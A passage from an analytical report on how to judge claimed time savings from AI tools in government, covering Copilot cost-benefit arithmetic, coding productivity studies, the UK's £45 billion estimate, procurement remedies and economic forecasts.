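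The rest of the survey evidence raises doubts about the 95-minute figure. Nearly half of the participants described themselves as sporadic users, and participants found about half as many uses for ChatGPT as they had predicted. All were volunteers, and the state warned that they were not representative and that their experience would not predict other employees' results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated the figure in August 2026 and correctly described it as self-reported. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day in a similar pilot, also based on surveys.

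### When a large saving is believable

| Tool | Headline claim | Published records | Evidence that would test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 75,000 days a year | Running cost, checking time, agreement with experts | All staff hours on similar consultations, with and without the tool |
| Coding assistants | 56 minutes a day | Licences and use of the tool | Finished changes by teams with and without the tool |
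| Magic Notes | 44% to 50% less administration (Ealing) | Number and length of recordings (Kent) | Time to an approved record, with and without the tool |
| ChatGPT in Pennsylvania | 95 minutes a day | Survey answers only | Times for the same tasks done without the tool |

The saving claimed for Consult is proportionally the largest of the four, and for a single consultation it is also the most credible. People used to read every response, so the work was expensive and its cost was sometimes recorded on an invoice. Officials can compare the tool's answers with those of human coders. Most importantly, one misclassified response barely changes the totals, so checking a sample is enough, and the sample does not have to grow with the number of responses.

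Each social work record concerns one person, so an error such as a false report of suicidal thoughts does not average out across a caseload. Because someone has to read every AI draft, a council should expect to save minutes on each record, and should treat a claim that a tool has halved the paperwork as unproven until the council has timed the checking.

Code falls in between. Automatic tests can catch some errors with little effort, but a reviewer still has to understand the change. A large efficiency claim for a coding tool would be believable if it were based on released work, which departments already log. With a general chatbot, staff choose their own tasks and often leave no record of how long those tasks took before, so a buyer would have to time a few common tasks before handing out the licences.

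## Turning saved minutes into money or better services

Even a carefully timed saving is only a number of minutes. To decide whether a tool is worth its price, a public body has to estimate what those minutes are worth. For a tool that staff use every working day, the sum is:

yearly value = licences × share of licences in use × net minutes saved a day ÷ 60 × working days × share of freed time put to useful work × hourly staff cost − yearly cost of the tool

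The yearly cost is the lifetime cost divided by the years of use. It covers licences, training, integration with existing systems, security, and checks by people other than the user, such as a supervisor's second reading. It leaves out users' checks of their own drafts because the net minutes already account for them.

### A worked example with 1,000 staff

Suppose a department buys Microsoft 365 Copilot for 1,000 staff. Microsoft's UK list price is £23.10 per user per month before VAT, or £277.20 a year. Large buyers can probably pay less. Verdict, a technology news site, thought the government could get about 20% off. The NHS contract, which covers 505,000 users, works out at about £238 per user per year if it lasts one year, and less if it lasts longer. Microsoft also charges extra, based on use, for advanced work that a user hands over to the AI, according to its *Flexible Copilot plans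 for every organisation*.

Licences may also be the smaller part of the bill. A Microsoft-commissioned study by Forrester (2025) modelled Copilot at an imaginary company with 25,000 employees. Over three years, licences made up $5.7 million of the $17.1 million total cost. Training and the time staff spent exploring the tool cost $6.9 million, and implementation and management cost $4.4 million. The study did not list colleagues' checks as a separate cost. If the department's costs followed the same pattern, it would spend about £800 a year in total for each £277 licence.

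The median full-time civil servant earned £38,770 in April 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). Adding an assumed 40% for employer pension contributions and National Insurance gives about £54,000, or £33 for each of 1,650 working hours a year.

The example assumes 220 working days and 80% of licences in use, the share that Microsoft's records showed in the Government Digital Service (GDS) trial. It uses daily savings of 26 and 19 minutes, from the civil service evaluations, and a lower case of 10 minutes. Averaged over all licences, the lower case comes to eight minutes a day, which is about what two of those evaluations imply if the people who didn't reply saved nothing.

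The table shows the net value per year for all 1,000 licences.

| Net minutes a day | Costs counted | 0% of freed time put to use | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Licences only | −£277,000 | £352,000 | £981,000 |
| 26 | All costs | −£800,000 | −£171,000 | £458,000 |
| 19 | Licences only | −£277,000 | £183,000 | £642,000 |
| 19 | All costs | −£800,000 | −£340,000 | £120,000 |
| 10 | Licences only | −£277,000 | −£35,000 | £207,000 |
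| 10 | All costs | −£800,000 | −£558,000 | −£316,000 |

If all costs are counted, the department breaks even when each active user saves 33 minutes a day and puts a quarter of that time to use, or saves 17 minutes and uses half. If only licences are counted, the break-even points are about 11 and 6 minutes.

Verdict's estimate for the GDS trial was much more favourable. It valued the 1,130 years of staff time at about £50 million, against just over £5.5 million for licences, and called this roughly a tenfold return. Verdict took the government's total at face value and assumed that every minute was useful and that the licence was the only cost. If staff save the same 26 minutes, but 80% of licences are in use, a quarter of the saved time is put to use and all costs are counted, the department gets back 79p for every pound it spends.

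#### Which input matters most

The value of the time is the product of the benefit inputs, so a 10% change in any of them changes that value by 10%. The uncertainty in each input matters more. The next table starts from 19 minutes saved, 25% of freed time put to use and all costs included, which gives a loss of £340,000. It then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Net yearly value |
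|---|---|---|
| Share of freed time put to use | 0% to 50% | −£800,000 to £120,000 |
| Yearly cost per licence | £800 to £277 | −£340,000 to £183,000 |
| Hourly staff cost | £24 to £56 | −£466,000 to −£20,000 |
| Net minutes a day | 10 to 26 | −£558,000 to −£171,000 |
| Share of licences in use | 60% to 100% | −£455,000 to −£225,000 |

The staff cost range runs from the most junior administrative grades to grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service. The other ranges are judgements, and different judgements would change the order. Still, the share of freed time put to use has the largest effect, and none of the civil service evaluations of Copilot measured it.

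Forrester's 2025 model assumed that 50% of the time saved is put to use. Forrester calls this figure its own standard, so it is a convention rather than a finding about Copilot. The model reports a return of 116%, but $14.8 million of its $36.8 million in benefits is profit from extra sales, which a government department doesn't make. If the model's sales, marketing and customer service staff did office work instead and saved the same nine hours a month as everyone else, the benefits would be about $31 million, still well above the cost of $17.1 million. If staff also put only 25% of the saved time to use, the benefits would fall to about $16.6 million, and the investment would make a small loss.

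### How much freed time becomes output

Estimating how much of the saved time is put to use requires counting the work done before and after the tool is introduced. Public services have rarely done this. The best example is probably Rotenstein and colleagues' study of AI scribes, which estimated that they saved 13.4 minutes per eight hours of appointments and added 0.49 visits a week.

At about 28 visits a week, the extra visits would fill around 63% of the time saved, however long a visit lasts. This figure is rough, since both estimates are uncertain. It is also likely to be near the top of the range for public services, because a clinic manager can turn spare minutes into another slot in the appointment book, while a policy adviser who finishes an email early has no similar schedule to fill.

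#### More code and fewer releases

Software developers leave records at every stage of their work, so researchers can trace a time saving through to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

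The gains shrank at each stage. Developers using every type of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable because, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, which can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose 140%.

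Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks: people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where *A* is the code AI helps to write and *H* is the human work that follows, both starting at 1:

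output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. The same logic applies to a council that drafts letters three times as fast but has one manager to approve them.

The study also covered four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that organisations build for internal use, which includes much of what governments write, and they measure quality only indirectly.

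#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The target was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

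Not all of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adopting AI of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

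The typical change got larger, so the company did not get its extra output by splitting work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. But the work per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to 84%. A public body whose rules require a person to approve every change could not save time this way. He and colleagues also warn that their checks do not measure the value of the added code.

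The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A department with ageing systems should probably expect a gain closer to 12%. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use. He and colleagues cite a separate public-sector study that found no significant change.

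Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool by then, rose about 20 times between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. At the April 2026 rate, the tool costs more than $10,000 per developer per year. A department that assumes a fixed licence fee for a usage-priced tool could therefore get the cost badly wrong.

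### When a saving reduces the budget

HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) calls cashable savings "cash releasing". In its example of a non-cashable saving, ten staff handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system lets them handle 150. The department could have kept output at 100 and cut the budget, but it chose to handle more queries. HM Treasury accepts both kinds of saving as efficiency savings, provided they are net of costs, last beyond the first year and do not damage the service.

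To count as cash releasing, a saving must also have happened by the time a department reports it, and the evidence must be good enough to convince an impartial outsider. Multiplying surveyed minutes by salaries would not meet that standard. However, the framework itself states that Scout, an AI tool for reviewing major projects, has saved about 50% of the time in those reviews, without explaining how this was measured.

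In the worked example, saving 26 minutes a day frees about 76,000 hours a year, equal to 46 full-time posts. But each post combines the time saved by 22 licence holders. They may include lawyers, analysts and press officers, who can't easily do one another's work. Removing a post is more realistic where dozens of people share a single queue, as in a call centre, because the remaining staff can absorb a leaver's cases.

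To break even in cash, the department would have to do without about 15 posts, at £54,000 each, for as long as it keeps the tool. About five of those would pay for the licences alone.

An organisation can turn saved time into money without redundancies by leaving posts empty when people resign, paying for less overtime or hiring fewer agency workers. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at GlobalData, was therefore too strict when he told Verdict that saved time becomes a saving only if the organisation restructures and makes people redundant. Forrester's *The Value Of Copilot For Microsoft 365 On Public Sector Organizations* (2024), also commissioned by Microsoft, quotes a government official who couldn't recruit enough social workers and relied on agency staff. The official expected saved time to reduce that spending, and any reduction would show up in the agency's invoices.

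The same Forrester study reports a fall in spending of up to $208 per user per month. This figure comes from assuming that Copilot and related improvements cut a $2 billion budget by 0.5%, then dividing the $10 million saving by 4,000 users. The percentage is based on interviews with five people and a survey of 27. Because the budget cut is an assumption, the result cannot be evidence that Copilot reduces spending.

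Most savings reported by the UK government reduce budgets. According to evidence given to a House of Commons committee, £3.4 billion of the £4.4 billion in audited savings for 2021-22 was cashable. Common sources included expert help with negotiations. Negotiating a lower price reduces a department's bill, whereas saving staff a few minutes on email seldom does.

### What the time is worth if the budget stays the same

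Non-cashable savings can still be valuable. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Why is it so hard to measure AI’s effects on productivity?* (2025) that most productivity improvements in history came from workers doing things faster, which left them time for something else. She wants better data on time use because AI could also take up people's time.

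A small saving can do the most good where there is a backlog. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and decides 980, so its backlog grows by 20 a week. If a tool raises output by 3%, the office decides about 1,009 and the backlog shrinks by nine a week. A backlog of 450 would be gone in about a year, with no change in staff or budget. This works only if the tool speeds up the step that is causing the delay. Writing letters faster won't help if applicants are waiting for a medical report.

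Other freed time goes to staff who used to finish their work unpaid in the evening. The formula gives this time a value of zero because the employer gets no extra output. Staff would value it highly, and some may stay in their jobs longer. Forrester's 2025 model estimates the savings from better retention by assuming that staff turnover falls from 20% to 19% by the third year and that replacing a leaver costs 30% of a year's pay.

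A one-point fall in turnover among the department's 1,000 users would mean ten fewer leavers and save about £116,000 a year. That would cover roughly 40% of the licence costs, or 15% of all costs. Turnover would have to fall by about seven points for this saving alone to cover all costs. Forrester took the one-point fall from interviews and a survey, and a department could check its own figure against its staff records.

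Quality is harder to price. The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) states that better quality does not produce a cashable saving, but a more accurate benefit decision still matters to the person who receives it. The formula can also overstate the value of freed time. If managers use that time to give social workers heavier caseloads, the formula counts all of it as put to use, even if each family gets a worse service.

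A department that wants to claim these benefits needs figures from before the tool arrived. Before it hands out the first licence, it can record queue lengths, the hours staff work beyond their contracts, resignations and errors found on appeal.

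## How efficiency claims affect what governments buy

A department that has not timed its own work has to rely on someone else's efficiency figure when it buys an AI tool. Relying on that figure can cause harm in the business case, the pilot, the contract or the renewal, and different people can catch the problem at each stage.

### From business case to renewal

British officials justify large purchases in a business case that follows the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book. Time savings matter in two of the business case's five parts. The economic case weighs all the benefits against the costs, so valuing every claimed minute at full pay makes a purchase look better than it is. The financial case covers what the department can afford. An inflated figure does more damage there because the department may give up budget in exchange for time savings that never happen. The Green Book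 tells officials to correct for optimism, so a finance team is entitled to reduce a figure taken from elsewhere before using it.

Officials who make cuts based on an efficiency figure need to know how it was calculated, but that information is quickly lost. In March 2026 Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office. In the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes a day saved by Copilot. He presumed, correctly, that users had reported the figure themselves. He also asked whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security staff. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had published its method nine months earlier. If the figure reached the committee without that method,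 a council's finance officer is unlikely to receive both.

A pilot should correct any errors in the business case, but one that asks volunteers how much time they saved will probably confirm the case as written. Internal auditors could object to such a pilot. *Digital transformation in government* (2024), a guide from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, advises audit and risk committees to question managers about early work they may have underestimated and skills they lack. Committees already asking these questions could also ask who the comparison group is.

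By the contract stage, few people are left to challenge a vendor's efficiency claims. The UK government spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers, and 15 of its 6,000 commercial staff manage those suppliers full time, according to CPOstrategy's *New report calls for step change in UK government digital procurement* (2025), which covers a Public Accounts Committee report. That is over £900 million each. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that departments often specify a product instead of the outcome they want, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025). Under such a contract, a supplier of 1,000 licences has met its obligations once the licences work, even if they save no staff time.

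When a contract comes up for renewal, the department has little to check the vendor's original figure against, because staff are used to the tool and the old way of working has gone. Many departments never had a baseline. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* suggests that targets for finding out what services cost would sharpen departments' focus, but would require a significant cultural shift.

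### Where the £45 billion came from

The largest efficiency claim in British government came from a government department, not a vendor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *State of digital government review* (January 2025) put "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. The technology secretary called this a "£45bn jackpot". The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*, but the estimate was scaled up from work by the Central Digital and Data Office, a team of civil servants, so it is best treated as an agency claim.

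DSIT gave the breakdown in a written answer to a member of the House of Lords, Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025):

| Source of the benefit | £ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | 36 |
| Moving services online | 4 |
| Reducing fraud through digital checks | 6 |

The parts add up to £46 billion, which is consistent with the estimate of "over £45 billion". The estimate covers digitisation in general, including online forms and fraud checks that need no AI, but nearly four-fifths of it comes from automating routine tasks, which the government expects AI to do. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that the minister Feryal Clark wrote in a note that using AI to streamline services could cut the current spending baseline by 31%. Most of the estimated saving, though not all, therefore depends on what AI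 can do.

#### How routine tasks became £36 billion

Officials first estimated how much of each grade's work is routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports these estimates, which Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. The share was 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48% for executive officers, and 43% and 23% for the next two grades up. DSIT told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had assumed all routine work could be automated. Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) adds that DSIT assumed the same of 10% of non-routine work. Finally, officials scaled the result up to the whole public sector.

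The 100% assumption matters most. Copilot users in the GDS trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, while the estimate implies that executive officers would free at least 48%. The comparison is a little unfair, because redesigning a service can remove a task altogether and an office assistant only speeds it up, but an assumption alone is not enough to justify an eightfold gap. Someone also has to take responsibility for routine work, such as a standard letter refusing a benefit.

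Davies, asked whether he agreed with the assumption, said he did not know what a routine task was, and doubted that the government did.

The scaling is hard to check because the official accounts of it differ. According to the written answer, officials started from an analysis of the civil service, but according to Clark's note, the analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police. This matters because only about one in eleven public sector workers is a civil servant, and most of the others teach, nurse, patrol or care for people. The total is far too high if officials applied the clerical share of a government office to a primary school, but it may not be if they adjusted for each profession.

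The £45 billion figure also went from being a minimum to a maximum within five months. Clark's note gave £36 billion as the conservative end of a range for automation that went up to £72 billion. Adding the other two items gives about £46 billion to £82 billion, which is 4–7% of public spending of roughly £1.2 trillion, the same range as in the review. But in June 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025), Clark described the benefits as "up to £45 billion". There is no sign that anyone had redone the analysis.

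#### What MPs and expert witnesses made of it

Peers and MPs asked several times how the savings figure was calculated. The first written answer said that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, that the investment needed would be substantial, and that a more detailed method would follow. When a peer asked again for the cashable share, the cost and a breakdown by department, the May 2025 reply referred back to the review. In October 2025, Davies told MPs that the review did not explain how the figure was calculated. Clark's note gave no date for when the savings would be achieved.

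Davies thought £45 billion in productivity improvements was more achievable than the same amount in cuts, which would have to come from salaries or infrastructure because they make up most public spending. He added that the quickest gains often come from working wi-fi, or a laptop that doesn't take half an hour to start.

Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, was less critical. She told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at first, then many smaller projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%. She did not think anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved. Her assessment seems the fairest. An estimate made this way can help a government decide where to look for savings, but it can't show how much a given purchase will save.

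### Whether the estimate changed the budget

The Spending Review of June 2025 set departments' budgets for the following years and promised "a step change in investment in digital and AI". According to Digital Watch, the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing said that estimates of up to £45 billion informed this commitment. But when asked why the Spending Review had left the figure out, the Treasury minister Darren Jones replied that it was a long-term estimate, and that departments would instead deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

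Both accounts could be true. The estimate probably helped make the case for spending more on technology, while the Treasury left it out of its calculations. Davies said the departments' published efficiency plans add up to about £8 billion or £9 billion, a fifth of the headline figure, and he found this much more reasonable. About three-quarters of the plans mention AI, but they give almost no detail on how much each project is supposed to save. DSIT advised departments on their plans, according to a Cabinet Office letter to MPs.

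An inflated claim could still do harm in this way. The 5% target applies whether or not AI saves money. A department that counted on AI for part of the target and saved less than it expected would have to find the rest elsewhere, perhaps by leaving posts empty, and outsiders could mistake those savings for gains from AI.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed "hype" among four barriers to digital government, with the "supposed" £45 billion as its example. The MPs argued that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and lead them to expect that over-optimism will be rewarded. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but it is plausible that one bad figure could lead to others in this way.

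The committee also wanted departments to publish what they spend on digital technology each year. The government replied that its financial systems could not produce the figures, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without those figures, nobody can calculate the return on the spending. By the time it replied, the government had abolished DSIT, the department that made the estimate. The same month, the Institute for Government called on the chancellor to publish as much detail on savings as the previous government had.

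### Do the claims change decisions?

Nobody has measured how far inflated claims distort public purchasing. Published contracts that cite a vendor's claimed time savings as the reason for buying are hard to find, and governments often publish no record of trials that end in a decision not to buy. The known cases don't show a consistent effect.

A local test can outweigh a vendor's figure. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and Anchorage, Alaska, turned down Draft One after trying it, although price was also a factor in Manchester. Some departments that bought the tool may have tested it and been satisfied.

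By contrast, the environment department, Defra, spent more after a pilot on computer code was said to have done nine months' work in four weeks. It set up its own programme, and wider pilots followed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). More testing was a sensible response, because the claimed tenfold gain rests on a guess about how long the work would have taken the old way.

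The NHS bought Copilot for 505,000 staff after announcing a saving of 43 minutes a day, but the purchase may not have depended on that figure. Its internal estimate, a saving equivalent to 3,600 posts, implied only about three minutes a day for each member of staff. At £50,000 a post, that is £180 million of staff time a year, against a contract worth about £120 million, so even the lower estimate could cover the licences, though perhaps not the other costs. HM Revenue and Customs reportedly found a saving of about 12 minutes a day in a randomised trial, and still planned to reach 50,000 licences. That is just above the 11 minutes at which the licences alone paid for themselves in the earlier example of a department with 1,000 staff, if people put a quarter of the time to use.

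In these two cases, the headline figure may have affected the publicity more than the decision to buy. It could still have influenced how many licences the organisations bought and how quickly, and whether anyone thought another trial was worthwhile.

Several other motives lead to the same purchases:

- **Bundling.** Adding Copilot to existing office software, or Draft One to existing cameras, is much easier than running a competition between suppliers.
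- **Staff shortages.** A probation service short of thousands of officers will try almost anything that promises hours, and the same shortage leaves nobody free to time the work.
- **Political pressure.** The prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to send AI teams into every department and said nobody should spend time on a task that AI does better and faster. The consultant Richard Pope told MPs that AI had become "synonymous with savings", which can push aside simpler digital reforms.
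- **Staff wishes.** Many users want to keep tools that make work less tiring, even if they save no time.

These motives make it hard to isolate the effect of a claim, because an official who already wants the tool has little reason to question a favourable figure. The order of events gives a rough test, since an evaluation cannot have persuaded a department that signed a contract before it was finished. The University of Wisconsin's hospital bought its scribe licences before its trial results came out, and the British government was already expanding Copilot before two of the three civil service evaluations were published.

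Researchers could directly measure how efficiency claims affect purchases. They could ask for the business cases of 50 councils that considered the same transcription tool, note how many minutes each assumed it would save and where that number came from, and check whether councils that assumed larger savings were more likely to buy. Alternatively, they could show procurement officers offers that differ only in their claimed savings. Either study would cost little compared with the contracts.

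### What the remedies cost

#### Pilots with a comparison group

The main drawback of holding the tool back from some staff is delay. In the example with 1,000 staff, saving 26 minutes a day and putting a quarter of that time to use gained £352,000 a year, with licences as the only cost counted. Making half the staff wait six months would forgo about £88,000 of that. If all the costs are counted, the same purchase loses £171,000 a year, and the wait saves about £43,000. Delay is therefore expensive only if the tool is as good as claimed, which is in doubt.

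For a small council, an evaluation could cost more than the tool's licences, but councils could share one. Ten councils using Magic Notes would learn more from running the same trial together than from ten separate surveys, and each would pay less.

#### Access to logs

Police agencies that use Axon's Draft One often cannot identify which reports were written with it, though an evaluator would need those reports to measure the tool's effect. EFF found that police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of Axon's most promoted customers, could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in the text that staff could search for. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to identify theirs, an Axon representative wrote that the company tracked the reports internally, and exported the data for them.

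Axon's Draft One discards its first drafts, so a police department can't measure how much officers change them. An Axon manager said that keeping drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. The burden is real, since defence lawyers would ask for the drafts. California still passed a law in 2025 that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report.

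Contracts could require the supplier to provide, free of charge, records of when each user requested, edited and approved a draft. Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use these records to rank them, so an agreement to report only group averages is probably necessary. The records will not help if the people who receive the drafts refuse to accept them. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI, which eliminated the saving there.

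#### Payment tied to results

A department could hold back part of the fee until it has measured the saving. Suppose 1,000 licences cost £277,000, the vendor promised a saving of 26 minutes a day, and half the fee depends on how much of that saving is achieved. If the measured saving is ten minutes, the department pays £138,500 plus ten twenty-sixths of the other £138,500, or about £192,000. The £85,000 it keeps could easily pay for the measurement, but with 100 licences it would keep only £8,500, which probably would not be enough.

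Suppliers can fairly object to contracts that tie payment to time saved, because they can't control whether managers train people or leave licences idle. They will charge more for the risk, and a company as large as Microsoft may refuse a small customer. Paying for speed also rewards careless checking, so the contract has to include a measure of errors.

A government buyer can ask the vendor to guarantee its advertised saving in the contract. A refusal gives the buyer some evidence, at no extra cost, that the figure may be unreliable.

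#### Break clauses

A break clause lets the buyer leave a contract early, usually in return for a smaller discount. It is useful only if the buyer has evidence about the tool before the deadline for using the clause. The Department for Work and Pensions took ten months to publish its Copilot results, too late to help another department decide whether to use a break clause at 12 months.

Buyers also have to be willing to use the clause. MPs urged the government to end the NHS data platform contract with the American company Palantir at its 2027 break, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). They were concerned about dependence on a few American suppliers rather than a failure to deliver savings. The government neither agreed to this nor ruled it out.

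#### Published evaluations

Publishing an existing evaluation costs almost nothing, though it may be embarrassing. Some software companies forbid customers to publish performance tests. Public bodies should check the licence for such a term before signing, because they can usually have it removed then but rarely afterwards.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK government already tells departments to consider a randomised trial first when they evaluate AI. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must also, with some exceptions, set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results against them at least once a year. The indicators do not have to include time saved. One such as "system available 99.9% of the time" would satisfy the law without measuring efficiency.

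AI-specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In May 2026, DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that most of its deadlines for acting on the MPs' report about AI in government had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The delayed work included frameworks for buying AI. The June 2026 committee report also called for a published framework for judging digital spending and yearly progress reports from each department, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

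In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memo on how federal agencies buy AI. It encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts and tells them to secure terms that let them keep monitoring how well a system works. It does not bind states, cities or counties, which run nearly all of the police departments that buy report-writing tools.

### What the law does about false claims

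American law requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this requirement, advises that an advertisement quoting one customer's results will usually imply that other customers can expect similar results. In principle, this guidance applies to a vendor that advertises the time saved by its most satisfied customer.

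The best-known cases about AI concern claims about something other than efficiency. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no fine, and agreed to explain its accuracy measures. The case was about accuracy, but accuracy also affects how much time the software saves. A hospital that believed the figure would have told its staff to check the summaries less, and would have counted those minutes as saved.

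The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv Technologies came closest to addressing an efficiency claim. Evolv sold AI weapon scanners to schools, among other customers, and the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated what they could detect. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting, among other things, the scanners' labour costs compared with metal detectors, and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The right to cancel is probably worth more to a public buyer than a fine, because a fine would go to the government that brought the case. In a third case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the service it advertised as a "robot lawyer" matched a human lawyer.

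None of the three cases concerned the minutes a drafting tool saves, and a case that did would be hard to win. If a vendor states that users reported saving 22 minutes, and users did report it, the statement is true even if the logs show no saving. British buyers would have the same difficulty. They can claim for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact led them to sign, but a forecast or an accurately described survey seldom counts as one, and many contracts exclude anything the salesperson said beforehand. A buyer who wants to rely on a claimed saving therefore needs it in the contract, along with the method for measuring it.

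## How time-saving figures enter economic forecasts

Economists who forecast growth can't test a claimed time saving on their own staff, as a buyer can, so they take savings from other people's studies and scale them up to a whole country. The harm an inflated figure does to a forecast depends on its source and how heavily the forecast relies on it.

### The task-based formula

Many forecasts that start from time savings follow Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, used this rule:

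productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The calculation is a version of Hulten's theorem. If bakeries make up 1% of the economy and bread becomes 10% cheaper to make, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same people and equipment. That gain is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

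Acemoglu used four inputs, three of which *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) takes up again with newer data. The share of tasks exposed to AI, 19.9%, came from ratings of American jobs by Eloundou and colleagues, who had used both human raters and GPT-4. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of those tasks within ten years, a share he took from research on computer vision. For the saving he averaged two early studies, one of call centre workers and one of people doing writing tasks, and got 27%. That is a saving on labour alone, so he multiplied it by labour's share of the cost, 57%:

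0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

After ten years the economy would be about 0.7% more productive than without AI, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the two studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The saving is one factor in a multiplication, so any error in it passes through in proportion. The next table halves and doubles it.

| Average saving on labour | Productivity gain after ten years | At the size of the UK economy |
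|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.35% | £11 billion a year |
| 27% | 0.70% | £22 billion a year |
| 54% | 1.41% | £44 billion a year |

The last column assumes a UK economy of about £3.1 trillion a year, which follows from the debt interest figures in *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster. The conversion is rough because the other inputs describe American jobs. But even if the saving is doubled, the estimated gain for the entire British economy is slightly less than the £45 billion a year that the government hopes to gain from digitising the public sector alone.

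The three figures from the council office described earlier for the same tool in the same month, 33%, 20% and 6%, would produce gains of 0.9%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Errors in the inputs also compound, so if all four were 25% too high, the result would be almost two and a half times the correct figure.

### Where forecasters get the saving

#### Published trials

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also relied on published trials. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports that the OECD expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with 0.2 points in a forecast from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and 1.5 in a 2023 forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's formula with newer studies and a wider range of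 occupations, and estimates about 0.15 points a year, roughly double his result.

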